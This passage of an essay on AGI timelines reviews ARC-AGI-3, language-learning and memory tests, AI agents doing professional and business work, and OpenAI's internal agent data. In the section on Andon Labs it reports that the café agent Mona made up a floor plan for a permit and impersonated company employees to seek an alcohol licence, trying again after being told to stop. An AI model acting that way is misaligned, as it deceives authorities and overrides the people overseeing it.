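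### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize's main reason is that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, which makes them much tidier than most of what people learn. A new employee, for example, has to deal with results that take months to appear and colleagues who disagree about the goal.

Efficiency in actions is also only one kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. If they finish 42% of their attempts, as on the public games, each finished game costs

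$12.78 / 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35

so Astra cost roughly ten times as much as a person. LEAP's definition of AGI allows five times. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling so fast that this objection may not last long.

In its technical report, ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence a moving target, and plans a new test whenever AI masters the old one. Each success may therefore lead to another test rather than a declaration of AGI. This approach is reasonable as long as ARC Prize can keep finding tasks that ordinary people learn easily and the best AI can't. If it could no longer find any, that would be much stronger evidence of AGI than a perfect score on a particular test.

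Each test has also lasted a shorter time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 89% after about 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Faisal says ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas. That is a different ability from learning quickly, and many people would struggle with it too.

### Commercial video games

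Commercial games are longer and richer than ARC Prize's, but they make much less controlled tests. OpenAI lists several that GPT-5.6 Sol could play, including Pokémon FireRed, which it finished using only what was on the screen. However, that game came out in 2004, and many guides to it are online. The model also completed the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player rewrites the rules.

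The most novel of these examples is Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after Sol's training data ended. Sol beat one of its randomised daily challenges. But this was a single successful run, and the first Slay the Spire has many of the same rules and a huge number of published guides. A person who had never played either game would start with much less relevant knowledge.

Matching agents and people on the amount of practice is just as hard, because an agent can write thousands of words of analysis for each hour of play. The reports also usually omit how many failed runs came before the successful one. These games show that agents can keep working toward a goal for many hours, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test, but they provide little evidence about whether agents learn as quickly as people.

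### Learning a language from a grammar book

A rare language makes a better test, because a few documents may contain almost everything an outsider can learn about it. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua and almost no presence on the web. They gave language models a grammar, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. One of the researchers learned from the same materials, so the human and the models had the same instruction.

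The study scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their letters matched a correct version. Translating into Kalamang, the person scored 57.0 and the best model scored 45.8. Translating into English, the person scored 51.6 and the best model 44.7. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person. The study tested only one person, so we can't tell whether a typical adult would have done better or worse.

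*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), by Seth Aycock and colleagues, separated the book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar. Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. The models generalised well from pairs of sentences but gained little from explanations of the rules, whereas a person can read that verbs go at the end and apply the rule immediately. All of these models are more than two years old, and today's are far better at following long documents, so they may not have this weakness.

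### Keeping a skill for months

ARC-AGI-3 and the Kalamang tests measure learning over minutes or hours. ARC Prize describes carrying a lesson from one level to the next as continual learning, but the lesson only has to last until the game ends. An employee has to remember what they learned in January, update it when the procedure changes in March, and get better at similar work all year.

Saved notes can cover some of this. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills for itself and revises its own instructions as it plays. The agent started Pokémon Red and Emerald with no saved memories or ready-made tools, and got somewhere between the early and middle parts of the games. That shows useful learning over a long task, but people finish these games. The agent also played only Pokémon, so it didn't have to retain one skill while learning a very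 different one.

Tests of long-term memory mostly check whether a system can find facts. In *LongMemEval* (2024), Di Wu and colleagues tested chat assistants with 500 questions about long conversation histories and found that they were about 30% less accurate when the information was spread over many sessions. Better search and larger memories can fix much of that drop.

Changing the parameters instead risks catastrophic forgetting. *TRACE* (2023), by Xiao Wang and colleagues, trained language models on a series of unrelated tasks and then retested their old abilities. One model with 13 billion parameters solved 28.8% of a set of school mathematics problems before the training and 2% afterwards. Developers have better methods now, and larger models may forget less. Outsiders can't repeat the test properly on this year's best models, because the companies don't release their parameters.

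A more useful experiment would teach people and an AI agent fifty unfamiliar games over several months, then retest them on the first few without warning. It should also measure whether the fiftieth game takes less practice to learn than the first. People would forget many details but would probably get better at learning new games. An agent with good notes might remember every rule and still approach the fiftieth game much as it approached the first.

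Because of the newest results, critics can no longer claim as much as they could in March. The best models can now work out a small, unfamiliar game with less trial and error than most people. But nobody has shown them turning months of varied experience into lasting skill as well as an ordinary employee does. The software that raised their scores on ARC-AGI-3 only has to store information about one game at a time.

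## AI systems in real jobs and businesses

In ARC Prize's games, which last minutes or hours, players know at once when they have finished a level. Many of the jobs that AGI would have to do give slower feedback. Someone running a café, for example, may not find out for a year whether a new menu was a good idea. AI agents have now tried quite a few of these jobs.

### Why messy work is hard to train for

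Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs a huge number of attempts and a quick, reliable score for each one. Code suits it well because a program can run the tests in seconds. Lee says workplaces are different because tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Wiblin adds that the effects of a chief executive's choices appear only over weeks, months or years, and even then nobody may be able to tell whether the choices were right.

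Some arithmetic shows how little a café can teach. Suppose a new menu raises average daily sales by 2%, while sales normally vary by about 20% from one day to the next. For the improvement to stand out from the noise by two standard errors, the owner must try each menu for *n* days, where

0.02 = 2 × 0.20 × √(2 / n)

This gives *n* = 800. Testing both menus takes more than four years, and by then the customers and competitors have changed. A coding agent can get thousands of clearer signals in an afternoon.

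Developers have ways around this, but each has a drawback. A simulated café gives fast feedback, but its simulated customers may not behave like real ones. Human or AI judges can score a business plan immediately, but training then favours plans the judges like, which may be confidently written and still lose money.

Redwood Research thinks performance drops most when an agent can't check its own work, even if the developer could check it during training. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the analysis in early 2026, also found that agents' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general skill at carrying out tasks. He suspected that judgement came mostly from pretraining, which he thought was progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. That is one person's impression, but if it is right, dates for whole jobs based on trends in clean tasks will be too early.

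### Professional tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval is the most controlled test of AI on professional work. Experienced professionals wrote computer-based tasks from 44 occupations, including estate agents and personal financial advisers, and graders chose between the AI's answer and a human's. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models won about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's answer over Claude Fable 5's in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

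However, people scored the original answers, while AI models scored the later ones. AI graders may favour the way other models write, or miss mistakes they would make themselves. Wiblin points out that less than a year earlier the AI graders had still preferred the human answers, so they don't automatically favour AI, and the models must have improved a lot. The improvement is therefore more certain than the figure of 5%.

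GDPval also gives the model a clear brief, whereas a financial adviser often has to work out what a client wants, notice that a document is missing and ask for it. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments drawn from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This difference doesn't show how either model compares with a human consultant.

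The same launch included a measure of reliability. On AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got each of the others wrong at least once. People can be inconsistent too, but a company that wants to stop checking the work needs to know in advance which answers to trust.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to paid employment because it tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Agents get the same briefs and files, and succeed when evaluators judge their work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort,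 compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is a very fast rise for work that no program can score. In log-odds, it is a step of about 3.3 in 13 months. The logistic curve that METR uses can turn that into doublings of the time horizon, given a value for *β*, the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer:

doublings = 3.3 / β

If *β* is 0.56, the value found for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the horizon doubled 5.9 times, or once every 2.2 months. With a steeper curve, where *β* is 1, it doubled every 3.9 months. Nobody has measured *β* for freelance projects, so these figures are rough, but neither suggests that progress was slower than on METR's clean software tasks.

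Some of the gain may come from easy fixes that can't be repeated. An agent that produces a corrupted file or half a video fails the whole project, and better tools can prevent that without improving the agent's judgement. A freelance project is also more clearly defined than a permanent job, because the client has already decided what to buy and will judge a single finished product. Even so, this result is evidence against the view that AI is improving slowly at everything except code and mathematics.

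### Simulated and real businesses

Vending-Bench 2 tests whether a model can run a simulated business for a long time. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, choose stock, set prices and make as much money as it can. Wiblin reports that as of July 2026 the models were finishing with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

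The human figure is an estimate. The best strategy is rather odd, since it involves persuading suppliers to sell their goods for almost nothing and selling only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some newer models earn less because their developers have trained them to behave more ethically. Still, a sensible person would work out how to win the game, and the models mostly don't.

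AA-Briefcase, which came out around the same time, tests models on about a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. They have to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance people's conflicting demands. The best model, Fable, fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

That score sounds worse than it is. If a task had 20 separate requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 in

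0.84^20 ≈ 3%

of cases. A colleague who got 84% of a month's work right would be useful, if someone else found and fixed the remainder. AGI would have to do without that person, or at least need one no more often than human staff do.

In the AI Village, models attempt real-world projects, alone or together. Wiblin lists their successes over one to two years: $2,000 raised for charity, an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended, $200 of merchandise sold, 39 people recruited for an experiment, and 98 subscribers to a newsletter. Earlier models lost track of their tasks, and people had to intervene. Newer ones stay on task but spend too much time planning. The project has changed its models, tasks and software too often for these results to show a trend.

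Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas, and manages them through the messaging app Slack. It usually orders the right food and coffee for the day, but it sometimes misses the ordering deadline, leaving the café with none.

Mona's other mistakes are harder to imagine from a human manager. It made up a floor plan of the café for a permit application. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and when fresh tomatoes kept going bad, it bought canned ones for the sandwiches.

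After two months, the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. If it had no other income, sales covered about 40% of the roughly $26,000 it spent, some of which presumably went to opening costs. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its agent, Luna, handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no strategic planning. Luna once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras up for sale.

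Those accounts date from early July, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released, so current models might do better. They also include no human comparison. Most new cafés close within a few years, and a first-time owner might have lost as much money. Giving several people the same budget and premises would show how much of the loss was due to the agent, but nobody has paid for that experiment.

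The type of error is more informative than the losses. A manager who orders eggs that nobody can cook has failed to connect two easily found facts. This kind of failure seldom appears in benchmarks, because the task's author has already gathered the relevant facts. Wiblin thinks the models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work, and he would treat a profitable shop as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

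### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies can see how agents perform on thousands of real tasks because their own researchers use them for work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that examined these sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Sessions with an uncertain outcome were left out. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long.

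In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks worth four to eight hours.

The rates varied widely by kind of work, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also describe.

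| Kind of work | Success without help | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
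| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | OpenAI |

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the ranking, since on its own it would put code near the top and communication near the bottom. Task length probably explains part of the pattern, because a person can write a progress report faster than they can build a new serving system. Different standards may also play a part. A slightly clumsy message is still usable, while a small fault in the code that serves a model can affect millions of users.

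These tasks are also only the part of research that people chose to delegate, usually after someone had decided what was worth doing. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

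### Naam's argument that the gap is growing

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* asked why AI had not automated most short office tasks, such as writing emails, if it could do hour-long ones on METR's tests. In November 2026, Ramez Naam used the new company data to answer that question in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, arguing that the tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

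Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its model Gemini 4 Argon. When Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons, he got about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The evidence for a widening gap comes only from OpenAI, since Google's chart covers a single period and Anthropic has published nothing comparable.

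Few people dispute that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and people disagree about what this means. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Part of the 33-fold difference may come from how the tasks were timed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise for METR's original tests, but staff who already know the software may need only a tenth of the time. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take, but OpenAI doesn't specify how well that person knows the code. If the estimates are for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, a task that METR would record as three hours could count as 18 minutes.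 This could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about 3.3 to be explained by messiness and everything else.

Naam accepts the factor of ten but says the gap is much bigger than that. He is right that the familiarity of staff with their work matters to an employer, who wants to know if an agent can replace the person who usually does it. But this familiarity is a reason to lower METR's figures, and does not show that agents are bad at messy tasks.

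Months earlier, in the same Redwood Research analysis, Greenblatt had estimated that agents' horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were shorter than on METR's tasks by a factor of only two or three, and that the difference wasn't growing rapidly. He didn't have OpenAI's data and gave no formal measurement, so his estimate can't refute Naam's, but it is consistent with the gap that remains after adjusting for familiarity.

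OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, whereas METR gives each model the same set. As agents improve, researchers may give them vaguer and harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also learn which requests usually fail and stop making them, which would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could explain part of the rise in success.

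The classifier adds its own errors, because it estimates both how long the work would take a human and whether the AI succeeded. TechRadar notes that work can look finished but contain mistakes that need a lot of correcting, and a classifier could easily count such work as a success. METR also estimates some of its human times. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra says that METR has had to guess more often for its longest tasks, which matter most for current models.

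OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of whether the gap is growing. The middle of the two-to-four-hour range is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is about 5.7. METR's logistic curve, drawn through these two points for each month, gives the following horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
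|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success agrees with Naam's, although he had raised OpenAI's numbers to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Progress on real work looks far slower than on METR's tasks at 80% success, but at 50% it is nearly as fast as METR's four-month trend, and the gap is growing only slightly.

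The 80% trend is fragile, however, because it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon that month would have been about six minutes, and the doubling time would have been 4.5 months instead of 19. The 50% doubling time would have changed much less, from five months to 3.6. Naam's monthly data should make his estimate steadier, but he compares June with October, and the benchmark trend predicts only one doubling in four months.

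Failures unrelated to ability could also lower the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail because the researcher was unclear, changed their mind or asked for something impossible. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the remaining tasks (0.80 / 0.85) to reach 80% overall, and even a perfect agent could not reach 90%. Naam corrects for this, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Human assistants would also fail at some of these requests, and OpenAI has not published a success rate for them.

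Marcus complains that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. That is a fair reason to care about Naam's choice of 80%, because a company can't leave an agent unsupervised if half its work is wrong. The missing data also means the trend is least certain at the success rates that matter most for replacing staff.

The effect on the date depends mostly on whether the gap stays constant. A constant 33-fold gap costs

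log₂(33) ≈ 5

doublings. That is 20 months at the fast pace of four months each, or 35 months at the older pace of seven. Google's 41-fold gap would add another month or two. A forecaster who expected AI to handle month-long software tasks at 80% reliability in spring 2028 would expect the same on real work by late 2029.

A growing gap could cost far more. It takes 9.3 doublings to get from 16 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, and the date depends on how long each one takes:

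| Doubling time of the 80% horizon on real work | Month-long tasks, counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Late 2029 |
| 7 months | Early 2032 |
| 12 months | Early 2036 |
| 19 months | Mid-2041 |

Naam has good evidence that agents are much less reliable on real work than METR's tests suggest, and weaker evidence that the gap is growing. OpenAI's 50% horizon and the Remote Labor Index both suggest that agents are improving rapidly on real tasks. If OpenAI keeps publishing these figures, another year of data should make it fairly clear which row of the table is closest to the truth. It would also help if OpenAI's researchers recorded how long they take to do a random sample of the tasks themselves.

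### More code, but not many more releases

Even when agents succeed, the people around them may not get much more done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company later reverted no larger a share of them than before. But developers under orders to produce more changes can split their work into smaller ones, and reviewers with twice as much to read may miss some faults.

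According to MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

Ordinary bottlenecks can account for the difference between code and releases. Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is

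(1 − s) + s / 2.8

A 30% increase in releases means each takes 1 / 1.3, or 77%, as long as before. That makes *s* about 36%. This is the result we would expect if writing code had been about a third of the job, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers had been the rest. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the calculation uses the largest increase in coding.

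This is partly evidence about ability, because a system that could do the whole job would also speed up reviewing and planning, and releases would rise much more. But a company whose rules require two people to approve each change may review code at the old pace even if an agent could review it well. Downloads are an even less direct measure of ability. People have only so much time for new apps, so total downloads might hardly change even if every developer became ten times as productive.

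OpenAI's own staff face fewer of these obstacles. They know how to use the tools, and their employer wants them to. In October, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. At the October rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000, more than most companies pay a programmer. Agents ran for a combined total of about 46 hours per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

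OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

times as productive. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These are opinions and may be too generous, but they make it hard to argue that the agents are mostly for show. They are just as hard to square with AI that can do the whole job, because a team with such a system could give up all its staff.

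Since OpenAI has few barriers to adoption, most failures there probably reflect what agents can't yet do. At a hospital or law firm, the limits of the technology are much harder to separate from the habits, rules and legal duties of the people who would use it.

### Why adoption may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four steps: researchers invent a method, developers build products that use it, people decide to try those products, and companies and laws change to accommodate them. AI methods can improve in months, but the later steps depend on how quickly people and institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Electricity also took decades, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods to suit it.

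Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Before a hospital could replace its doctors with an AI system, even one that did well on exam questions, it would have to run trials, decide who is liable for errors, connect the system to patient records and retrain its staff. They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. Many people may use a chatbot every week and still do nearly all their work as before.

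Events since 2025 have partly contradicted the expectation that AI would be adopted slowly. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, and programmers moved to coding agents within months. But software was likely to come first, because developers can try a tool on their own, check the result and undo any damage. The wider economy shows no large effect so far.

Most definitions of AGI leave adoption out, so these facts alone are weak evidence about when it will arrive. An AI could be able to do every accountant's job while tax law kept them all in work for another twenty years. And a company that replaces its call-centre staff with a mediocre chatbot to save money has not shown that AI can do the job as well as they did. Optimists who cite rising usage and sceptics who cite flat productivity statistics both make the mistake of treating these figures as measures of ability.

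Slow adoption could still delay AGI by limiting the workplace experience that Erdil thinks AI needs. If hospitals and courts are slow to adopt AI, developers will collect little data on how to do the jobs there well, and simulations may be a poor substitute.

AI research has almost none of these delays. The companies that build the agents are also their most eager users, can record every session, and can train the next model on what went wrong. If AI needs practice in real workplaces to learn whole jobs, it will probably learn to do AI research long before it can run a hospital department. Forecasters who expect automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from much less practice can expect other jobs to follow soon. Without such a discovery, the wait could last as long as employers take to let AI into those jobs.
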